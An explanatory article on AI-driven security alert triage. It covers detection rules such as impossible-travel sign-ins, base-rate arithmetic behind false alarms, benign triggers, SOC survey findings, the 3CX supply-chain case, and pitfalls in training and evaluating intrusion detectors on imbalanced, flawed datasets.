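# AI intrusion alerts that operators can audit and trust

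## From network activity to an alert on an analyst's screen

Intrusion detection means watching computers, accounts and networks for signs that someone has broken in or is trying to. Most large organisations leave this to a security operations centre (SOC), a team with its own tools, either in-house or at an outside provider. Software does most of the watching and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. A human analyst then judges whether the alert deserves action. SOCs now let AI systems make some of the decisions about which events deserve an alert, which alerts can be closed and, sometimes, which machines to cut off from the network. Real attacks are very rare among the events these systems process. The people who run the SOC still have to answer for the results.

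### One login, step by step

Suppose an employee's account signs in to company email from Lisbon and then, forty minutes later, from Warsaw. Each sign-in creates a log entry with the account name, the time, the network address and a location estimated from that address. Neither entry is suspicious alone, but together they imply a journey at about 4,000 km/h.

Two kinds of detector can pick this up. The first is a detection rule, a fixed condition that a person has written. *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026), a rule that the security software company Elastic wrote for Microsoft's login service, matches when one user has two successful sign-ins that are at least 500 km apart and imply a travel speed of at least 800 km/h. It skips sign-ins that software performs in the background, because those routinely pass through cloud regions far from the user. On Elastic's settings,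 the rule runs every 30 minutes over the last 90 minutes of logs. It has a severity of "high" and a risk score of 73, which is a label on the rule and not a probability.

A learned model works from past data instead. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection compares a sign-in with the user's earlier behaviour. It ignores places that colleagues regularly use and VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another location. It needs a learning period of 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. Microsoft defines sign-in risk as the probability that the request did not come from the account's owner, and rates it low, medium or high.

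A rule can also act on a model's output. Elastic's *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in* rule raises an alert when Microsoft's system has marked a login as high risk. An analyst who opens that alert sees that the rule matched, but the reason the login was marked as high risk is inside Microsoft's model.

The logs and alerts collect in a SIEM, a security information and event management system. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), government guidance for practitioners, a SIEM is software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. Much of the work is dull and consequential. One product writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress", and clocks in different time zones have to agree, or an ordinary journey turns into an impossible one. If only 10 of an organisation's 12 directory servers send their logs, the SIEM has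 a blind spot over the other two. (Some SOCs reserve the word "alarm" for what the SIEM produces by combining several tools' alerts.)

The next step is triage, when an analyst first decides whether to close an alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOCs usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attackers that alerts have missed. Many SOCs give Tier 1 analysts a playbook, a written procedure for each type of alert. For a travel alert, the investigation guide in Elastic's *M365 Identity Login from Impossible Travel Location* starts with a review of the user behind the sign-ins. The analyst checks whether this person travels or uses a VPN,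 and whether the Warsaw session did anything the employee never does.

Much of the information analysts need to explain an alert is not in the logs. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One described a sudden flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team, sitting at the next desks, couldn't explain. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Explaining alerts is harder for analysts at outside providers because they see only the data the customer shares. One engineer said that most analysts at such a provider are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raise a lot of them.

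If the login looks hostile, someone ends the session, resets the password and checks what the intruder touched. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can carry out some of these steps from a predefined playbook. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples, and warns that a badly configured platform may take the same actions against ordinary users.

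### Four outcomes and three rates

Any decision to raise an alert or stay silent can turn out in four ways. Take an invented month with 10,000 logins, ten of them by attackers:

| | Attacker's login | Legitimate login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert raised | 8 (true positives) | 92 (false positives) | 100 |
| No alert | 2 (false negatives) | 9,898 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

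Precision is the share of raised alerts that are real attacks, which in this example is 8 of 100, or 8%. Recall is the share of real attacks that raised an alert, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless logins that raised an alert, 92 of 9,990, or about 0.9%. A vendor can advertise the 0.9% while an analyst complains that 92 of every 100 alerts are wrong, and both are describing the same detector. The two figures differ so much because attacks are rare. The term "base rate" also needs a stated population, because attacks make up 0.1% of the logins but 8% of the alerts.

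The rates also depend on which stage is measured. Ndichu and colleagues separate detection, which creates alerts, from screening, which sorts alerts that already exist. Suppose an AI triage system receives the 100 alerts, closes 80 and escalates 20, and seven of the eight real attacks are among the 20. Its precision is 35% and its recall is 87.5%, but the organisation has caught only seven of the ten attacks, because the system closed one and cannot recover the two that never raised an alert.

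Those two cells are also the hardest to fill in with real data. Attacks that nobody notices go unreported, so a SOC usually learns its recall late and only in part. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre with the forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the same period. They found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the attacks.

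### False alarms and benign triggers

The term "false positive" covers two kinds of alert, and the difference matters to anyone trying to reduce them. If the Warsaw sign-in came from an address that a faulty database placed in the wrong city, the alert is a false alarm because the activity the rule describes didn't happen. If the employee was using a VPN with an exit in Warsaw, the rule matched what its author intended, but the activity was legitimate. An interviewee in a study by Alahmadi and colleagues called this a benign trigger. Another gave the example of a rule that correctly detects vulnerable versions of Java in companies that already know they run many of them.

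The title of their study comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms in his or her SOC were false positives. The figure is one person's impression, and the researchers concluded that most of those alarms were benign triggers, so it is a poor measure of how well the tools work.

Some cases fall between the two. One customer sold drop-leaf furniture or something similar, and every order containing the words "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because the same words are a database command to delete data. The text matched the signature exactly, but the signature was still a bad one. The SOC could not turn it off because real attackers use those words too.

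Fixing a false alarm takes a better rule or better data, while handling a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation. That knowledge is often written as an exception ("ignore this VPN"), and attackers can use any exception to avoid detection. SIEM makers have built the distinction between false alarms and benign triggers into their products. Microsoft made analysts who closed an incident in its SIEM, Sentinel, choose a reason from a list that separated "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" from "False Positive, incorrect alert logic".

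Precision also depends on whether failed attacks count as real ones. Of the 115 million alerts that Yang and colleagues studied, 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from attacks that did no damage, and 0.01% came from successful attacks. The precision of these alerts is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and over 27% if failed ones count too. The figures cover only network alerts from one research facility with an unusually open network, so other SOCs will have a different mix. Any precision figure still means little unless its author says what counted as an attack.

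### What "autonomous" can mean

Vendors apply the word "autonomous" to at least three arrangements, and each goes wrong in its own way.

The system may only advise. It scores the login, gathers evidence or proposes a verdict, and an analyst decides. The main danger here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough independent checking.

The system may close alerts by itself, which already happens without elaborate AI. In 2024 a Sentinel customer asked on Microsoft's support forum why incidents, most of them about unfamiliar sign-ins, were closing as benign without anyone touching them. Pothuraju (2024), in *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, explained that the login service dismisses the risk when the user takes certain steps, such as passing a further identity check, and that the incident then closes too. That policy may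 be sensible, but the customer had been running it without knowing.

The system may instead act on the network by blocking an address, disabling an account or isolating a machine. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, a router has automatically blocked the addresses involved in a subset of alerts since 2020.

These options are hard to rank from mild to drastic, because some mistakes are easier to notice than others. An employee whom the system locks out by mistake will phone the help desk within minutes, but an attacker won't report that the system wrongly closed an alert. Leaving everything to people can also fail. In the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, as Alahmadi and colleagues recount it, a newly bought tool detected the malware and a SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the SOC in Minneapolis did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malicious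 file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

A single product can combine all three, closing alerts about the company's own VPN, locking accounts in obvious cases and handing the rest to a person. Researchers call this last step deferral.

### Explanation, accountability and decision efficiency

Operators ask three things of such a system, whichever arrangement they choose.

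Analysts want to know why an alert was raised. The travel rule explains this with almost no extra work, since it gives two places, two times and a speed, which an analyst can check in a minute. A model's "high risk" label gives the analyst no starting point for checking it, and several practitioners in the Oxford interviews complained about black-box tools for this reason. A model can come with a generated explanation, but that needs checking too, because it is faithful only if it reports what determined the output.

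Accountability is a separate requirement, meaning that someone can check a decision afterwards and answer for it to a manager, customer or regulator. This requires both a named person with authority over the system and an audit record that stores the evidence, software versions, reasons and actions an outsider needs to reconstruct what happened. The Sentinel customer, for example, had a closing reason on file but could not work out what had closed the incidents.

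The third demand is decision efficiency, meaning attacks found per unit of human time. In the invented month, if each alert takes 15 minutes to read, an analyst who reads all 100 spends 25 hours and finds eight attacks, or 0.32 an hour. An analyst who reads only the 20 that the triage system escalated spends five hours and finds seven, or 1.4 an hour. Efficiency more than quadruples, but the alert for the eighth attack is closed unread and that attacker is now inside the network. Whether the trade is good depends on what the analyst does with the 20 hours saved and what the attacker does next, and the efficiency figure measures neither.

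### Use and complaints in 2026

AI is now common in SOCs, though its use is often improvised. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the SANS Institute, a security training company, polled 444 practitioners with sponsorship from the security vendor Horizon3.ai. In that survey, 36% said AI or machine learning was a defined part of their SOC's operations, and another 43% said they used such tools outside any defined workflow.

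A second SANS survey asked 536 security and IT professionals how well the AI works. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Only 27% of the users call their deployment mature, and 7% call it fully autonomous. The sample leans towards adopters, since every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to. The survey also has commercial ties. SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, including Microsoft, Google, Fortinet and Arctic Wolf, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

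Bromiley's survey is less favourable to AI than one might expect from its backers. Sixty-three percent of respondents said that AI had fallen significantly short in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. They complained mostly of false positives, new kinds of attack that the tools failed to recognise, and confident wrong answers. About two-thirds said AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times. These figures are not error rates, because the survey did not record the total number of alerts. Twenty bad leads would be a fine record among a hundred thousand alerts but a dreadful one among fifty. Part of the rise from 45% to 63% probably reflects heavier use.

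Respondents' trust in AI varied by task. When asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 49% chose threat classification and 37% chose alert triage, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley attributes this to the tools doing well on structured problems and badly on new ones that depend on context. The most common worry about bringing AI into security work was transparency and trust in its decisions, cited by 40%.

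Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation software. In it, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations, far above the 7% in the SANS survey. The two figures could both be right, because a system can investigate alone and leave the verdict to an analyst. Dropzone also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated. The company has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure, but if it is anywhere near right, alerts that an AI investigates imperfectly would often not be investigated otherwise.

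Few teams could say which is better for them. When Bromiley asked how they measure whether their AI works, 45% said they track time and cost savings, and 25% said they track recall.

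## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A team can't tell from recall alone how many of its alerts are worth reading. That depends on precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, which falls as the false-positive rate rises and as attacks become rarer. When attacks are very rare, even a detector that seldom errs will raise mostly false alarms, because harmless events far outnumber attacks. This holds for hand-written rules as much as for learned models.

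### The formula

Suppose a detector watches N events and a share b of them, the base rate, are attacks. With recall r, it raises r × b × N true alarms. The other (1 − b) × N events are harmless, and with a false-positive rate f, it raises f × (1 − b) × N false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

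Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. In the invented month of logins, 0.1% of logins were attacks, recall was 80% and the false-positive rate was 0.92%. The probability that an alarm is a real attack is therefore 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0092), or 8%, the same as counting the alerts gives.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People can easily forget how rare the disease is and assume the chance is 99%, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

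### A million records a day

In the journal version of the argument, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small site with a few dozen workstations and a single security officer, who probably has other duties. The site's computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, since hardly any real figures were available. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 attack records in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

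Even a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001% would mark about ten of this site's 999,980 harmless records along with all 20 attack records. About a third of the 30 marked records would be false alarms.

Changing one quantity at a time shows which matters most. The rows for 70% recall and for one false positive in 1,000 are Axelsson's cases, and the others follow from the same formula.

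| Change from the starting point | Recall | False-positive rate | Intrusions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 a day | 67% |
| Lower recall | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 a day | 58% |
| Recall halved | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 a day | 50% |
| Ten times the false positives | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 a day | 17% |
| A hundred times the false positives | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 a day | 2% |
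| A tenth of the false positives | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 a day | 95% |
| A tenth of the intrusions | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 5 days | 17% |

The false-positive rate dominates because it has the most room to move. Cutting recall to a tenth would hurt precision exactly as much as multiplying the false-positive rate by ten. But recall cannot go above 100%, so an engineer who improves it from 70% to perfection gains only 1.4 times as many true alarms. The false-positive rates of two detectors can easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The base rate matters just as much, but the SOC doesn't choose how often it is attacked. (A stricter threshold for raising alarms lowers the false-positive rate, usually at some cost in recall, and the right balance depends on what each kind of error costs.)

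When the detector raises no alarm, it is almost always correct, because attacks are so rare. At Axelsson's site, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly. An advertised accuracy of 99.9% therefore means little without the detection and false alarm rates.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person will put up with. If ten records make one event, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One officer could perhaps check them all, but Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. No one had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

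### Counting alerts at a real SOC

Axelsson had to assume a number of intrusions, but Yang and colleagues could use forensic reports on actual intrusions at their supercomputing centre. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitoring tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day, and about 13,800 remained after automatic blocking. At one minute per alert, each of the nine members of the centre's security operations team would need more than 25 hours to read one day's remaining alerts.

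The shares of benign triggers, failed attacks and successful attacks given earlier describe the 14.4 million alerts from this later period, not the full 115 million. To find the alerts from successful attacks, the researchers took the attackers' and victims' network addresses from the forensic reports and searched the same day's alerts for them. They counted an alert as a failed attack if the centre's router had blocked it automatically, after removing sources they knew to be harmless. For benign triggers, they reviewed the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts and marked only clear cases. This left about 24% of the alerts unexplained.

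The 0.01% for successful attacks is a precision, so it is comparable to the last column of the table, not to Axelsson's base rate. It also depends heavily on one attack, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from the three successful attacks. One night in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert, but two minutes later the server began scanning outside machines, which triggered alerts for three and a half hours until an analyst cut it off. Without that attack, the count falls to 13 alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in a million. In another of the three cases, an internal account mining cryptocurrency produced one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts.

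The figure thus depends as much on how many alerts one intruder set off as on how good the rules were. Counting machines instead of alerts would give a steadier measure. The hacked server set off 1,100 alerts in four hours, while the average machine set off 0.14. When the researchers scored each machine by how unusual its mix of alerts was, all three attacks were among the outliers. This is promising, but three cases are too few to show that the method works.

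### Whether benign triggers weaken the argument

Before their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and found an apparent contradiction. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, but only six thought current intrusion detection systems inadequate, and seven disagreed. The interviews suggested an explanation, which is that many of the alerts analysts called false positives were benign triggers. One analyst worried when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday, but the customer kept different working hours. Another team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to an unfamiliar company, which the customer had just bought.

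The evidence that *most* false positives are of this kind is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. It rests largely on practitioners' impressions, above all those of one experienced incident responder. The supercomputing centre's figure of 49% is better evidence, but it depends on what counts as a benign trigger. About 2.7 million of the centre's 7.1 million benign triggers came from security firms it had hired to test its defences. Another 2.6 million were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something, which are hardly detections. Without those notices, benign triggers make up about 38% of the remaining alerts.

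Axelsson's formula still applies when a detector correctly matches a rule to harmless activity, because it works for any definition of "attack" that all its terms share. If "attack" means "activity that fits the rule", benign triggers count as true alarms and precision looks good. But an analyst wants to know whether somebody has broken in, so an alarm raised by a hired tester's scan adds to the false-positive rate.

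Removing the benign triggers would not solve the problem either. If the supercomputing centre deleted every alert that the researchers identified as a benign trigger or a failed attack, the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks would still be mixed with 3.4 million unexplained ones, for a precision of about 0.03%. Some of the unexplained alerts may come from attacks that nobody noticed, but precision would stay low unless a great many of them did.

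The arithmetic still holds, but where the false positives come from changes. A detector's false-positive rate depends on the organisation using it, so a vendor's figure from elsewhere may not apply. Benign triggers tend to come in large batches from a few sources, so a site may not need the almost impossibly precise detector that Axelsson's calculation suggests. At the centre, a list of the hired testers' addresses explained 2.7 million alerts.

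However, somebody has to know about those sources. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts without an obvious reason. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had built to test the blocking system. An AI system that triages these alerts faces the same obstacle, because network traffic does not reveal undocumented arrangements like these.

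### Writing better rules

Better rules can remove some of these alarms before anyone has to judge them. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial SOC's alerts for two customers, a large educational institution and an IT company. Over 390 days, the rules raised about 30 million alerts, while the SOC reported 42 incidents. A small minority of rules produced most of the noise, and about 80% of the rules that fired did so less than once a day.

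By inspecting 54 noisy rules and interviewing two experienced rule writers, the researchers arrived at six design principles. Four of them reduce noise:

- A rule should match the malicious act itself, where possible, and not something that merely tends to accompany it. One rule fired whenever a program used the default web identifier of the Go programming language. Some malware does this, but so does legitimate software.
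- A rule should fire only if the attack worked. A rule for Adobe's ColdFusion web software fired on any request for an administrator page, usually at servers that didn't run ColdFusion. The improved version also checks whether the server granted the request.
- A rule should not repeat itself. Throttling can limit it to, say, one alert per source address per minute.
- A rule should have exceptions for harmless software that is known to match it.

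The other two principles protect recall. A rule should match the parts of an attack that stay the same between variants, and it should match them wherever they appear in the traffic, so that an attacker can't evade detection by reordering a web request.

Teuwen and colleagues compared 182 rules in six groups, each covering similar threats. In the largest group, rules that matched the malicious act caused 78% less unnecessary work than rules that relied on a stand-in for it. Among nine rules for Log4j, a software flaw, checking whether the attack succeeded cut the work by 36% and throttling cut it by 99%. Matching broader features of an attack increased the work in three groups, so some of the gain in recall comes with lower precision. Exceptions, the most direct remedy for benign triggers, had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against them, because only eight of the 182 rules had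 any, and people may add exceptions mainly to rules that are already noisy.

An analyst at the SOC then rewrote some noisy rules, and the SOC ran the old and new versions for 27 days. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a reduction of 98%. The false-positive rate didn't necessarily fall by 98%, because throttling can combine a thousand copies of a false alert into one that is still false. The live trial also didn't measure missed attacks, so the researchers tested the rules on a public dataset of staged attacks. There, the new rules still caught every successful attack and ignored some failed ones.

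Merging alerts can also destroy evidence. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool combined many scans into one alert, so nearly half the alerts didn't identify a victim. Yang and colleagues could recover many of the missing addresses only from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

A cruder way to reduce noise is to switch rules off, often starting with the oldest. At the commercial SOC, switching off the rules that nobody had updated for more than two years would have meant missing 10 of the 42 incidents, which only those rules detected. One rule from 2014, written for the Zeus malware, detected a different infection that generated domain names in a similar way.

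Detection rules could be improved a lot before anyone buys an AI triage tool. Teuwen and colleagues trained a classifier to check two widely used rule collections against their principles, and used it to estimate that 96% of the rules lacked throttling and 85% lacked exceptions. They share an existing criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts often fail because the alerts they receive are so poor.

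### When the alarm was right: 3CX

Frequent false alarms also affect how people treat true ones. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, a company that makes internet telephone software. CISA's *Supply Chain Attack Against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to search their systems for signs of the attack. According to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023), the malicious versions carried a digital signature, which normally shows that software comes from its stated maker. NCSC New Zealand's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023) reports that the malware waited seven days before contacting outside servers and could steal system details and browser histories.

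Some customers had warnings a week before the news broke. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, quotes a customer who asked on 3CX's forum on 22 March whether other people's antivirus software was also reacting to the app. The alerts came from SentinelOne, a security product that also removed the app from customers' machines. TechTarget reported that forum moderators appeared to treat this as SentinelOne's error and told customers to contact that company.

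3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later explained that security tools flagged apps like 3CX's quite often, so "we didn't take it that seriously" (CyberScoop, *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*). The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), a summary of an interview with The Register, adds that 3CX repeated the check a few days later and got the same result. 3CX changed course only after the security company CrowdStrike reported the attack on 29 March, also the date of the first report in 3CX's *Security Incident Update*.

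Galea's first assumption was reasonable, because if earlier alerts about the app had nearly all been false, the next one probably was too. The mistake was to rely on a clean antivirus scan, which was weak evidence that the app was safe. Suppose 3CX gave the alert a 1% chance of being right and the antivirus engines would miss brand-new malware 90% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a clean scan lowers the probability of an attack only from 1% to 0.9%. Scanning again with the same engines adds little, because they are likely to miss the same things. For an app that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded, a 0.9% chance of malware still justified having an engineer find out what the app had been doing on the machines where SentinelOne stopped it.

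## Training and testing a detector with few examples of attacks

A person can write a detection rule if they understand one attack well, but a learned detector needs examples to train on. Attacks are rare, so most alarms are false and there are few examples. The shortage also makes detectors hard to test, because a test with only a handful of attacks proves little, and the usual ways of finding more tend to make detectors look better than they are.

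### Learning from attacks or from normal behaviour

Supervised learning trains a model on past events that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. The model then scores new events. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that such labels are expensive and error-prone, especially for new threats. Supervised models also tend to miss attacks that don't resemble the labelled ones. For example, a model trained on password guessing and floods of junk traffic is likely to miss an employee who quietly copies a customer database.

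Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks because it learns only from normal behaviour. A common tool, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then reconstructs the event from them. After training on harmless events, it reconstructs familiar activity well, so a large error suggests something unusual. But unusual activity is often harmless, and attacks can look ordinary. A Lisbon employee's first business trip to Warsaw will stand out, while an intruder who reads that employee's email from Lisbon during office hours may not. If the intruder was already inside during training, the model learns to treat the intrusion as normal.

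Some systems combine the two approaches. DeepCASE, which Ndichu and colleagues review, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation, but it is of little use until analysts have labelled a first set of groups.

### Making a few attacks count for more

Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events in a day and 100 of them belong to attacks. A model that labels every event harmless makes 100 errors. A model that catches 90 of the attacks but raises 900 false alarms makes 910 errors. Training that only minimises the number of errors will therefore favour the first model, even though it detects no attacks.

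The least invasive remedy is to weight the errors, which leaves the data unchanged. If a missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, roughly the ratio of harmless events to attacks, the silent model has a weighted error of 1,000,000 and the useful one has 100,900. However, the weights magnify anything odd about the few attack examples. A single harmless event mislabelled as an attack counts 10,000 times. Weighting also inflates the model's scores, so they need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities.

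Some field evidence supports this approach. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2023 system that used weighted errors and cut false positives by 53% on enterprise logs. That system also grouped alerts and automated some responses, so the reduction can't be attributed to the weights alone, and nobody tracked its performance over time.

Resampling changes the training data instead. Undersampling discards harmless events until the classes are closer in size. A fully balanced set for the invented day would keep only 100 of the 999,900 harmless events, and would probably not include the year-end backup or the hired tester's scan that later triggers a false alarm. Undersampling also does damage when events depend on each other. *No Data?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affected one another. Discarding events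 from such a graph breaks the chain of cause and effect that a detector needs.

Oversampling repeats the attack examples, so each of the 100 attacks would appear about 10,000 times. The copies add no variety and encourage the model to memorise the attacks. If an engineer makes the copies before setting the test data aside, the same attacks appear in both the training and test data, which invalidates the test.

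SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial attack examples by choosing two attacks with similar measurements and placing a new example somewhere on the line between them. The new example may not be an attack, or even possible traffic. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) altered and blended attack flows (records summarising one network connection each). Between 74% and 93% of the results broke basic arithmetic, such as the rule that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. SMOTE's errors may be smaller because it blends close neighbours, whereas Zaro blended different kinds of attack, but nothing in SMOTE prevents such errors.

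Developers can build such rules into generative models. ProvSyn, Huang and colleagues' system, learns the structure of real provenance graphs from small samples and generates new ones, using a filter to exclude impossible links. A language model then fills in the command lines, file paths and network addresses. Adding the synthetic graphs to the training data raised existing detectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their recall and their success rate on harmless cases) by up to 0.38.

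That gain is the best case among several detectors and datasets. These detectors mostly learn normal behaviour, so the gain probably came from more varied examples of ordinary activity, which is very repetitive in the public datasets. The gain is weaker evidence that a generator can supply useful new attacks. A generator that learns from known attacks has no information about unrecorded ones.

### Why accuracy and the ROC curve flatter a detector

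A detector usually gives each event a score, and the SOC chooses the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Here is how one invented detector might do on the day with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 events:

| Threshold | Alerts | Attacks caught | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99.99% |
| Strict | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.008% | 20% | 99.98% |
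| Medium | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 | 0.19% | 3% | 99.80% |
| Loose | 10,000 | 95 | 9,905 | 0.99% | 0.95% | 99.01% |

As at Axelsson's imagined site, the silent detector has the best accuracy.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarize it by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.97, but nearly all of that area lies at false-positive rates above 1%, where the SOC would face more than 10,000 alerts a day.

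Suppose another detector caught 60 attacks in its first 100 alerts and matched this one at the medium and loose thresholds. A SOC that can read 100 alerts a day would catch three times as many attacks with it, yet its area under the ROC curve would be only 0.0004 larger.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so it measures false alarms relative to real attacks. The area under this curve is about 0.06 for the first detector. Guessing would score only 0.0001, but 0.06 is still far too low for a detector whose alerts are mostly right. Recall at a fixed number of alerts is a simpler measure. If analysts can read 100 alerts a day, this detector finds 20% of the attacks, and its performance at looser thresholds doesn't matter to them.

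Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* that even balanced accuracy becomes unreliable when the imbalance is extreme. At the loose threshold, balanced accuracy is 97%, although fewer than one alert in 100 is real. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. At the same threshold, this coefficient is 0.09.

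Precision-recall curves can also mislead because they depend on the share of attacks in the test data. Hung (2026), in *An Explainable XGBoost-Based Framework for IoT Attack Detection*, used a public dataset of smart-device traffic in which 97.65% of the records are attacks. A detector that marked every record as an attack would have a precision of 97.65% on this dataset, so even a poor detector gets a high score.

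### Flawed datasets and leaky splits

Much of the research relies on CICIDS2017, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity with 40 hours of traffic and staged attacks. CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor appear in about two-thirds of the alert-filtering studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, even though both contain network flows and no alerts. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the errors users have reported in the two datasets, including duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and faulty labels.

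Other researchers have since corrected the 2017 data, but the corrected version still needs care. Zaro removed 384,774 of its 2.1 million flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. The remaining flows included 1.4 million harmless ones and only 104 web attacks. Published results are also hard to compare, because researchers merge, drop and thin out the classes differently. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in several papers that used the dataset and found that no two matched.

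The dataset may also be too easy. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that a basic decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, can separate its attacks perfectly. A perfect score can mean that the attacks really are that obvious, or that the data contain a giveaway.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) found that the "time to live" counter in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, probably reveals which traffic is an attack. Every packet carries this counter, and its value depends on the sender's operating system and distance. The dataset's makers generated attacks and harmless traffic on different machines, so a model can tell the two apart by recognising the machine, without learning anything about attacks.

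Atif and Ali removed this counter and trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. It scored 0.997 on the network it was trained on and 0.05 on a different one. When they removed seven more suspect measurements, the score on the other network rose to 0.81, but the score on the original network stayed at 0.997, so the usual test on one network would not have shown the improvement. Training on the second network and testing on the first still failed, with an F1 of 0.07.

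The way researchers divide the data can also make the test too easy. Many shuffle all flows and use, for example, 70% for training and 30% for testing. But an attack on a password may produce thousands of nearly identical attempts, and shuffling puts some of them in each set, so the model only has to recognise an attack it has already seen. One study that Campos cites reported 100% accuracy for a decision tree under such a split. Campos repeated typical experiments while keeping each attack campaign entirely in either the training or the test set, and concluded that careless splits often inflate the results. Models that had to name the type of attack frequently missed the rarer types.

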